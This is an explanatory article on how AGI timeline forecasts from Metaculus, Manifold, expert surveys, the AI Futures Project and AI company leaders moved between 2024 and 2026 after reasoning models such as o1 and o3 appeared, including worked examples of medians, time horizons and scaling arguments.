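# How reasoning models moved AI timeline forecasts, 2024 to 2026

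## What is an AI timeline forecast, and why could reasoning models change it?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. In everyday use, that level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do almost anything a person can do with their mind. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* describes how people in the field, when asked for their timeline, give the date when they expect AGI. Forecasters who study the question closely tend to spread probabilities over many dates and use a more precisely defined milestone.

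AI timeline forecasts come from websites that pool the public's guesses, surveys of AI researchers, and small groups that build quantitative models. One of the best known groups, the AI Futures Project in Berkeley, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, the published dates moved earlier, then later, then earlier again. Many commentators trace the first two moves to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first to draw wide attention.

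### Median date and modal year

A whole probability distribution is awkward to quote, so forecasters and journalists usually shrink it to one date. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened. The modal year is the single year that the forecaster thinks most likely. Suppose someone holds these views about a milestone:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
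|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later, or never | 45% | |

The modal year is 2027, and the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. This person can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while putting a 70% chance on the milestone not arriving by the end of that year.

Real AI timeline forecasts are skewed the same way, since a milestone can come only a few years sooner than expected but may come decades later. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives each author's distribution for when coding will be fully automated. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His median is about two and a half years after his 10% date and about forty years before his 90% date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose forecast was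 the earliest of the three, gave January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030 for the same probabilities.

The events of *AI 2027* followed its authors' modal year, the one they considered most likely. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Guardian, the Independent and others mistakenly compared that year with the output of a newer model in early 2026. The newer model's output came from setting every input to its median value, which gives neither the mode nor the median of the forecast and can differ considerably from the median of many simulated runs. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. That is a delay of roughly two and a half years, but measured from 2028 rather than 2027.

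### Six milestones

Metaculus, a site where users forecast public questions and earn points for accuracy, has run two questions on AGI since 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which the site later retitled with the words "weakly general AI", has four criteria, all within reach of a typical college-educated person. A single system must do the following:

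- pass a fairly undemanding Turing test, in which judges converse with a hidden partner and guess whether it is human;
- score 90% on the Winograd challenge, which is about working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data;
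- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The other question, about the "first general AI system", sets a higher bar. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a market that mirrors the Metaculus question, reproduces the criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. It must also assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, average 90% across a broad set of exam-style questions with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

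Neither list includes doing a job. The tests are mostly short, so a system might pass them all and still be unable to carry out a month-long project. Conversely, software might take over most office work while the stronger question stayed open because no robot could build the Ferrari. It is unclear how many users forecast the written criteria rather than their own idea of AGI.

Surveys of researchers typically ask about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task without human help. The AI Futures Project prefers milestones inside AI companies, because it expects AI that can do AI research to speed up everything after it. Its first milestone here, the Automated Coder, is an AI that replaces a company's programmers. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments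 and learning from them. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the comparison from AI research to nearly all mental work. These definitions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Milestone | Who uses it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | One system passes a simple Turing test, a pronoun test, SAT mathematics and an Atari game |
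| First general AI system | Metaculus, mirrored by Manifold | One system passes a hard two-hour Turing test, builds a model car, and does well on exam and coding problems |
| High-level machine intelligence | Surveys of AI researchers | Unaided machines outperform humans at every task |
| Automated Coder | AI Futures Project | A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work |
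| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| TED-AI | AI Futures Project | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Two people who agree about the technology can give dates years apart if they answer different questions. In August 2025 the median date for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was 19 April 2027, while for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) it was July 2032. About 1,700 people had forecast on each. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, produced a median of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the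 wording of the questions must account for much of the 69-year gap.

A single forecaster also gives different dates for different milestones. In January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for an Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, while Kokotajlo's medians were late 2029 and December 2030. An article that quoted Kokotajlo on coding and Lifland on TED-AI would make them seem five years apart, though their coding forecasts differed by a little over two years.

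Long records of one person's views need similar care because they can mix forecasts of different events. The AI Futures Project's table of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes a 2020 remark about a "point of no return" and a 2023 estimate of when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a November 2026 essay by Zvi, lists other meanings of "timeline", including the dates of a visible AI takeover and of human extinction. Some forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown when they gave their November 2026 dates, so a delay caused by the companies pausing would not show that their forecast was wrong.

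### What reasoning models added

For several years developers improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) across an enormous body of text, and picks up facts, grammar and some problem-solving on the way. By late 2024 many in the field worried that each tenfold increase in computation was yielding a smaller improvement. In February 2025 Kokotajlo mentioned "the pretraining slowdown" as one of the events that had probably shaped his intuitions when he moved his AGI median from 2027 to 2028.

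Reasoning models added two more ways of turning computation into ability. One is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2026) points out that this takes a lot of computation for what the model learns, because the model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and receive a single verdict, with no indication of which step was good.

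The other is inference scaling, which means spending more computation each time someone uses the model. Earlier chatbots answered almost immediately. A reasoning model can work for minutes, try an approach, find an error and start again. Developers pay for training once but pay for longer reasoning with every question, which affects how far each can be scaled.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Two of the scores in the December announcement surprised forecasters. On FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that can take professional mathematicians hours or days, OpenAI reported a score of about 25%, and no earlier model had passed 2%. When Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, ran the released o3 in April 2025, it scored only about 10%. On ARC-AGI-1,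 a collection of coloured-grid puzzles that most people find easy and that language models had nearly always failed, o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' spending limit and 87.5% with far more computation. The runs that scored 87.5% cost about $4,500 per puzzle, according to 80,000 Hours, and a year later OpenAI matched that performance for $11 per puzzle.

Such results might be a one-off jump from giving models time to think for the first time. Or they might mark the start of a faster trend, if companies could keep scaling RL and thinking time as they had scaled pretraining. Forecasters would predict quite different dates depending on which interpretation they accepted.

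### The time horizon

Forecasters most often compare these readings using the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. According to the Indian Express, METR collects software tasks, such as debugging code, setting up servers and training small AI models, and pays expert developers to do them to learn how long each takes. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate.

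Suppose an agent completes 95% of the tasks that take an expert 15 minutes, 80% of the one-hour tasks, 50% of the four-hour tasks and 20% of the sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours and its 80% time horizon is one hour. These hours are how long the human expert takes; the agent may finish in minutes. In practice, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results and reads the horizon from it. Kokotajlo has pointed out that, oddly, this fit can give a model a shorter horizon when it improves on some group of tasks.

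METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and more recently every three to four. If the doubling time stays fixed, the wait for a longer horizon is

wait = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon).

An agent with a four-hour horizon needs 5.4 doublings to reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours. That takes 38 months at a seven-month doubling time and 22 months at a four-month one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 63 and 36 months. A one-off jump that quadrupled the agent's horizon would remove two doublings, bringing either target forward by 14 months at the slower pace. A lasting change from the slower pace to the faster one would bring the working-month target forward by 16 months and the working-year target by 27. Much of the later argument over reasoning models is about which of these had happened. In December 2025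 Kokotajlo leaned towards a temporary speed-up, reasoning that companies had scaled up RL very quickly from 2024 and could not keep up that rate once RL made up most of their training computation.

To forecast a date for the Automated Coder from time horizons, a forecaster also has to guess how long a horizon it needs, which nobody can measure in advance. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

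METR's tasks cover only programming and AI research, and success on them is easy to judge. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they therefore overstate what AI can do in messier real work, and he points to figures that the companies have published about themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of infrastructure code. So even if the horizon on METR's tasks keeps doubling, people can still disagree about when companies could do without their engineers.

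### The three moves in outline

Forecast dates moved earlier from late 2024 into early 2025, as o1 and o3 appeared and *AI 2027* found a large audience. Lifland's AGI median moved from 2035 in mid-2024 to 2031 in April 2025, though Kokotajlo's moved later by a year. In the second half of 2025 dates moved later. By January 2026 the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was November 2033, compared with July 2031 a year before, and Lifland's AGI median was back at 2035. Dates began moving earlier again in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released strong new coding models on the same day. By April Kokotajlo and Lifland had each moved their Automated Coder medians earlier by more than a year. In the AI Futures Project's November update, all the forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed the work.

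## What did forecasting platforms and expert surveys record?

Metaculus has kept its two AGI questions open since 2020, so they provide a long record of how one large group's forecasts changed. The table gives the community median for each question on dates from mid-2023 to October 2026. "Months away" is the number of months from the reading to the median date. Most readings come from archived copies of the question pages, so some dates may be slightly off.

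| Date of reading | First general AI system | Months away | Weakly general AI | Months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | October 2031 | 99 | January 2026 | 30 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 78 | December 2026 | 23 |
| 22 February 2025 | April 2030 | 62 | | |
| 18 July 2025 | | | May 2027 | 22 |
| 9 August 2025 | July 2032 | 83 | April 2027 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | 92 | October 2027 | 24 |
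| 29 January 2026 | November 2033 | 94 | | |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 86 | | |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 78 | | |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | 80 | June 2028 | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 75 | August 2028 | 25 |
| 26 October 2026 | November 2030 | 49 | September 2027 | 11 |

The 2023 medians come from The Decoder's article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted on 18 July 2023. Eighteen months later, after OpenAI had released o1 and announced o3, the median date for the first general AI system was only three months earlier than the 2023 median. It then quickly moved earlier, reaching 4 April 2030 in late February 2025. An undated post reproduced by Longterm Wiki also gives a median around the middle of 2030, with a 25% chance that the system arrives before the end of 2026.

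Every other date in that column, including the one from October 2026, is later than April 2030. The Metaculus median was July 2032 by August 2025, moved to October 2033 at some point in the following weeks, and was back to June 2033 by the end of October. Because the median can move by several months within a few weeks, there is little reason to read much into small differences between neighbouring rows.

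The table has no reading between mid-2023 and the release of o1 in September 2024, but two undated Metaculus readings partly fill the gap. When 1,421 people had forecast the arrival of the first general AI system, the median was 29 November 2031. By February 2025 there were 1,499 forecasters, and the median was about twenty months earlier. On the weaker question, the median was 12 November 2027 with 1,516 forecasters and 11 December 2026 with 1,554. Both medians moved earlier by about a year or more while fewer than eighty people joined each question. Most of that movement probably came from existing users changing their minds, but without dates for the two readings, we can't tell whether o1 was the reason.

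### How much of the delay was only time passing

Between January 2025 and January 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033, a change of 28 months. The wait implied by the median grew from 78 months to 94, which accounts for 16 of those months. The other 12 are the year that passed between the two forecasts.

The size of the delay depends heavily on the starting point. From its low in February 2025 to January 2026, the median moved 43 months later, compared with the delay of two and a half years that 80,000 Hours described. Eleven of the 43 months match the time that passed, so the expected wait grew by 32 months.

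The 12 months are more than an artefact, though. If progress goes as a forecaster expected, the forecast date should stay roughly the same and the wait should shrink by a month every month. Someone who thinks in January 2026 that AGI is exactly as far away as it seemed in January 2025 has concluded that a year of work brought it no closer.

Some of that shift happens automatically. A forecast spread over many years gives some probability to the next twelve months, and if AGI does not arrive in them, that probability moves to later dates. Suppose the crowd had given a 5% chance of arrival during 2025. If it learned nothing that year except that AGI had not arrived, its new median would be the date to which the old forecast had given a cumulative 52.5%. In August 2025 the quartiles (the dates with 25% and 75% cumulative probability) were November 2027 and December 2041. With a spread like that,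 the 52.5% date falls roughly six to eleven months after the old median.

On the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (posted by the Metaculus user Anthony in 2020), the median forecast was 20 to 25 months away in every reading from the start of 2025 to July 2026. The median date moved twenty months later over about nineteen months, so the passage of time accounts for nearly all of the delay. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, a 2026 forum post, mentions the principle that consistent forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will next revise. Anyone who had noticed the weaker question staying about two years away could have predicted that its date would keep slipping, and should have moved their own forecast later at once. In the autumn of 2026, however, the median forecast was only 11 months away.

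### Were dates later than before reasoning models?

80,000 Hours also claimed that by the second half of 2025 forecasts had moved further out than they were before reasoning models appeared. This is true of the calendar date on Metaculus, where the January 2026 median forecast date for the first general AI system was 25 months later than the mid-2023 median.

The wait was slightly shorter, at 94 months compared with 99, so by that measure the crowd was about as optimistic in January 2026 as in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. The weaker question gives a similar result. Its October 2025 median was 21 months later than its mid-2023 median, but the wait had fallen from 30 months to 24.

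Opinion could have changed considerably between mid-2023 and September 2024, so this is a loose test. Individual forecasts give the claim some support. Lifland's AGI median in January 2026 was back where it had been in mid-2024, and Kokotajlo's was later than the 2027 he had held before February 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks well-known forecasters, found that the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved their forecasts later between 2025 and 2026. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, was the only one it tracked whose forecast moved earlier across 2025. The safest version of the claim is that by the end of 2025 most of these forecasters had reversed any shift toward earlier dates that o1 and o3 had prompted, and some had moved later still.

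### What researchers said in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish AI research, and it sent its 2023 survey to thousands of recent authors. Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 25% chance by the early 2030s. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that the 50% date in the 2022 survey was 2059, so it moved twelve years earlier between the two surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released.

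Combining these answers with the same researchers' much later dates for automating every occupation gives a median of 2073. Another inconsistency is harder to explain by the wording of the questions. The median respondent gave only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. An AI that could do every task could also do that job, so its probability should be at least as high as the 25% for the larger milestone. Researchers may know their own job well enough to see its difficulties, and think less carefully about everyone else's.

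AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes the sample as over 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. The month the survey came out, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one, but mathematicians have not yet formally validated the proof.

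Respondents answered the survey in the same month that OpenAI released the full o1 and announced o3. Many of them had probably not yet used a reasoning model for serious work, and few could have taken the o3 results into account. The survey is therefore more useful as a baseline for expert opinion before reasoning models than as a measure of their effect. It was published only after sentiment had swung twice more.

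More recent expert opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to forecast well. LEAP repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Its eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean commentary on how to grade AGI forecasts, the panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional on 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. FRI reported in June 2026 that the experts' median date for AGI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

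Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption the dates would be later, because the overall chance of arrival reaches 50% only when the chance conditional on arrival before 2100 reaches 62.5%, rather than 50%.

In the same spring, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was in the early 2030s, at least fifteen years before the LEAP experts' date. LEAP's definition leaves out robots, which should make it easier to meet, but unlike the Metaculus criteria, it requires AI to do nearly all professional office work at a competitive price.

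### Criteria, participants and thin markets

Differences in wording explain some of the gap between the groups, and can also distort how one group's forecasts change over time. 80,000 Hours points out that AI lags in robotics, which the question about the first general AI system includes. As language models improve, that question's exam and programming criteria become easy, and the date depends mostly on when a robot will assemble the model Ferrari. Good news about coding agents would then move the median much less than it would move a forecast about coding.

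The weaker question has a different problem. Companies train language models on a large part of the internet, so a developer would struggle to certify that the training data met the limit on SAT exams. Developers also have little commercial reason to try. A forecaster might believe that today's models are capable enough and still give a date years away, because the question resolves only once somebody carries out and announces the demonstration.

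A third Metaculus question, on how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI, shows how inconsistent the forecasts are. At the end of October 2025 the median answer was 32.8 months. Adding that to the median date for weakly general AI, 17 October 2027, puts superintelligence in July 2030, almost three years before the median date for the first general AI system. By October 2026 the median answer was 28.1 months, and the same calculation gave January 2030, still ten months before the median date for the first general AI system.

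Adding medians is only a rough calculation, and someone who takes the robotics requirement literally could expect superintelligence to arrive before an AI system builds a model car. The participants also differ, since only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,900 for the first general AI system. A small group of enthusiasts may well have shorter timelines than the larger crowd.

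Who takes part affects the main questions too. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus users are unusually interested in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition gave a 25% chance of general AI by about 2048, while in January 2025 Metaculus users gave the same probability for 2027. The difference is partly due to timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT. Between February and August 2025 the number of forecasters on the first general AI system rose by 16%, from 1,499 to 1,741, while the median forecast date moved 27 months later. Some of that movement may have come from newcomers with longer timelines. Metaculus does not publish separate medians for new and returning users, so the size of the effect is unknown.

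AI Impacts notes that Metaculus weights users' forecasts differently when it combines them into the community median, and recent forecasts count for more. A rule of thumb among users is that a question with n forecasters needs about √n new predictions before its median moves substantially, or about 44 for 1,900 forecasters. A few dozen active users can therefore shift the median in a week, while hundreds of old forecasts still count at a lower weight.

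In the October 2026 reading, the lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, more than a month in the past. Some users probably entered early dates and never updated them. Others may believe that an existing system already qualifies and that the announcement is only a formality.

Prediction markets are supposed to deal with this by rewarding people who correct a stale price. The Manifold market that mirrors the question about the first general AI system has attracted few such people, with about 23 traders betting play money. Manifold put the expected date at 2036.04 in April 2025 and 2036.38 a year later, a shift of four months. Over the same year, the Metaculus median moved more than two years later and then partway back.

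Manifold's figure is a mean, so it should be later than the median for the same beliefs. The market's range runs to 2100, so a small chance of a very late date makes the mean much later. Moving 10% of the probability from 2040 to 2090 raises the mean by five years but may not change the median. Traders also have to wait a decade for a payout, so they have little reason to correct a small mispricing. AI Impacts adds that markets cannot reward correct predictions of events that prevent a payout, such as human extinction, which some people think human-level AI might cause.

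Some forecasts have no resolution criteria. The *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published in October, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee points out that the same report counted a prediction from the previous year as correct only if every condition held, and asks how anyone will grade the AGI prediction.

### The crowd and the specialists in 2026

Both crowd and specialist forecasts moved earlier in the first months of 2026. FutureSearch found that every forecaster it tracked who changed their timeline between January and April moved it earlier. In late February, the median forecast for the first general AI system was April 2033, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. By mid-March, Longterm Wiki listed the median as September 2032, more than a year earlier than in January.

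Then the two groups' forecasts diverged. By April Kokotajlo and Lifland had brought their dates for automated coding forward by more than a year. In June the crowd's median on Metaculus was back to February 2033, and the weaker question's median kept moving later until July. That summer, the new coding models appeared to have impressed the specialists but left the crowd fairly unmoved.

The most likely reason is that the groups were forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project's coding milestone depends only on software, and the new models were directly relevant to it. The Metaculus question also required a robot. The specialists also publish new estimates with written reasons every few months and follow METR's results closely. Many of the 1,900 Metaculus users have little incentive to revisit a forecast that will not earn them points until the 2030s.

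By late October the crowd's forecasts had moved much further. In three months the median date for the first general AI system moved from October 2032 to November 2030, and the median for weakly general AI became almost a year earlier. The later end of the forecast moved most. In June the crowd gave a 25% chance to dates after June 2041, and by October it gave the same chance to dates after October 2036. Either forecasters who expected late dates had moved them earlier, or the crowd now included fewer of those forecasters.

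The drop came in a period when, as Todd reports, AI reached 94% on FrontierMath and OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem and then hundreds of other open problems. These mathematics results have little to do with the question's model-car requirement. If they caused the drop, many Metaculus users must have been forecasting something broader than the written criteria, such as AI progress in general.

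## Why did many forecasters expect AGI sooner after o1 and o3?

In the autumn of 2024, many people thought AI progress was slowing because larger pretraining runs seemed to be yielding smaller and smaller gains. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3, the Wall Street Journal ran a story about delays to GPT-5, the company's next large model. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (March 2025), Benjamin Todd argued that the newspaper had missed the bigger news that companies could now improve their models quickly without waiting for GPT-5.

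Todd's article lays out an argument that many people were making by January. According to this argument, companies could make models more accurate by letting them think longer, and companies had barely begun to scale reinforcement learning. The skills models learned through that training might extend beyond mathematics and code, and better AI programmers would speed up AI research.

### Accuracy for thinking time

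According to Todd, OpenAI showed that o1 became steadily more accurate on coding problems as its thinking time increased a hundredfold. Each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(thinking time).

Here a is the accuracy after one unit of thinking time and b is the gain from thinking ten times longer. If a model solves 40% of problems after one minute and b is 15 points, it would solve 55% after ten minutes and 70% after a hundred. The pattern must break down before accuracy reaches 100%, and each gain takes ten times as much thinking time as the one before. The pattern still encouraged forecasters because a company could keep improving its results without any new idea.

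Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. He equated an hour of thinking with about 10,000 tokens, roughly what a person could produce in that time. He expected models that could think for a month, and later for a year. Going from an hour to a working month takes about 167 times more computation per question.

He also argued that long thinking would give anyone willing to pay early access to future abilities. In his example, an answer that costs $1 in 2028 might be available for $100,000 in 2026. He assumes that thinking 100,000 times longer is worth a thousandfold increase in training computation. The 2023 Epoch AI estimate he quotes in support is a hundredfold increase, and only "in some cases".

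Few customers would pay such prices, but an AI company might, because it could train its next model on the expensive answers. The new model would then give nearly the same answers quickly, and the company could have it think for longer to produce better ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero used essentially this method to become superhuman at Go within a couple of days, without learning from human games.

### Reinforcement learning from a small start

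Training models to reason had not seemed to work before 2023 because the models' individual steps were too unreliable. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step chain correctly only 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A model that almost never reaches the right answer earns almost no reward, so it has little to learn from. This helps explain why this training began working rather suddenly once the underlying models were good enough.

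In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched many of o1's results, and published its method. Even a very simple version of the method worked, which suggested that researchers had many improvements left to try. The method was also cheap. Todd estimated that the computation for R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each spend $1 billion on theirs.

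Computation for training the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase takes five years. If companies could achieve that increase for reinforcement learning in one or two years, they would fit five years of ordinary growth into that time. But reinforcement learning could grow this fast only until it took up much of the training budget, so its small starting point was a better reason to expect rapid progress in 2025 and perhaps 2026 than to expect the same pace until 2030. Todd himself said that gains can come especially quickly at the start of a new paradigm.

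Reinforcement learning also eased the worry that companies would run out of text to train on. A company can give a model 100,000 mathematics problems, use a program to keep only the solutions with correct answers, and train the next model on them. That model can then attempt harder problems. This filtering helps address critics' warning that models trained on AI-written text would get worse, though it doesn't remove bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

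### From checkable problems to everything else

The strongest early results were on questions with definite answers. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the subject can mostly answer, while other people do badly even with half an hour to search Google. GPT-4 scored slightly better than chance in 2023. o1 scored about 70%, roughly level with the PhDs, and o3 scored above them.

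These scores don't show whether the skill would carry over to work that a computer cannot easily check, such as business strategy or organising an event. Todd expected it to carry over "at least a bit", and gave the example of o1 improving at legal reasoning, which he had learned about from a podcast. Many people were more hopeful because, according to 80,000 Hours, earlier training of chatbots to follow instructions and be helpful had generalised remarkably well to almost everything users asked for.

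Some evidence already suggested that the models' abilities did not generalise broadly. In March 2025 researchers gave several reasoning models, including o1-pro, o3-mini and R1, the problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the exam. Experts graded the written proofs, and no model scored above 5%. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, publicised the result. The test did not include the full o3, so the comparison with its FrontierMath score is imperfect. But a proof has to be right at every step, and the models had been trained mainly on problems where the reward depends on the final answer.

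### Better coding, faster AI research

Coding was the area where progress could feed back into AI development. SWE-bench Verified consists of real software problems that typically take about an hour. GPT-4, with a simple program that let it use tools, solved about 20% of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 50%, and o3 reportedly over 70%. METR's RE-Bench uses harder problems that resemble the work of AI research engineers. Agents built on o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than human experts when both had two hours, but the humans did better when both had around four hours.

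Todd thought AI companies might automate part of their own research before AI could do most office jobs. AI research happens entirely on computers, the researchers understand the work, and the companies don't need to persuade outside customers to adopt the tools. If he is right, modest effects on the wider economy would be weak evidence of how close AI is to speeding up its own development.

How much coding tools speed up research depends on how much of the work is coding. If coding takes a share p of an engineer's time and AI makes it s times faster, the engineer's overall speed-up is

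speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s).

If an engineer spends half their time coding and AI makes coding ten times faster, they work about 1.8 times faster overall. Instant coding would only double their speed. Todd counted this among the best objections to his own case, since engineers also have to decide what to build, coordinate with colleagues and understand huge code bases. For a larger speed-up, AI would have to take over much of that work too.

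### What the company leaders said in January 2025

In *Reflections* (2025), a blog post published on 5 January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to TIME, OpenAI had traditionally defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The post gave no date for AGI, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. It began by announcing a new paradigm of models capable of complex reasoning, so Altman evidently saw them as important. He also thought the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later he asked fans to lower their expectations, after teasers from OpenAI employees had led some to believe that the company already had AGI.

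Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Wall Street Journal at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January that he didn't know when AI systems would be "better than humans at almost everything". "I don't know exactly when it'll come, I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said. He thought it might take longer, though not "a whole bunch longer" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Chief Says AI Could Surpass 'Almost All Humans At Almost Everything'*). He told CNBC that he expected such AI in the "next two or three years". Amodei avoids the term AGI, which he called a "marketing term", according to Windows Central.

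Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in autumn 2024 that AGI might arrive in as little as ten years. In an interview published on 23 January 2025 (Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*), he said "we're probably three to five years away". By AGI he meant a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He said current models still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and he doubted that they could invent a game like Go. He did not say in the interview that reasoning models had changed his estimate.

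His forecast soon moved back. In March he told CNBC that AGI would emerge in the next five or ten years (Browne 2025, *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*), and Fortune (2026) reported the same range the following January. By June 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he was saying that AGI was only a few years away.

All three men had reasons to sound optimistic, since investors and customers are likely to pay more if they believe that AI will soon do most work. In his post, Altman mentioned the "crazy amount of capital" that OpenAI turned out to need, and that same month the company launched Stargate, a $500 billion project. According to The Decoder, Amodei described Anthropic's planned "virtual collaborators" in Davos. These AI assistants would write and test code and send emails on their own.

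But the leaders had similar incentives in autumn 2024, when they sounded more cautious, so self-interest alone does not easily explain the change. They also see their companies' models months before the public does. Todd noticed that Altman's new confidence coincided with o3, though he thought the leaders were probably too optimistic. Amodei's record is also a reason for some caution. On a podcast in 2023, he said that a model able to pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. Critics say he always predicts the same wait. His defenders reply that outperforming nearly everyone at nearly everything is a much harder milestone than holding a conversation.

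### Todd's case for 2030

Todd attributed recent progress to four drivers and projected each one forward. Agent scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools, remember results and keep working through a long task.

| Driver | What Todd expected |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | By about 2028, companies could train a model with 300,000 times more effective computation than GPT-4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Within about two years, up to 100 times more computation than for o1 |
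| Thinking time | Within about two years, the equivalent of a month per task |
| Agent scaffolding | Large improvements, but with more uncertainty than for the other drivers |

Companies were using about four times more computation each year, and better algorithms made each unit about three times as effective, so "effective" computation, which accounts for both, grew about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of roughly 250,000 in five years. Todd estimated that the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large.

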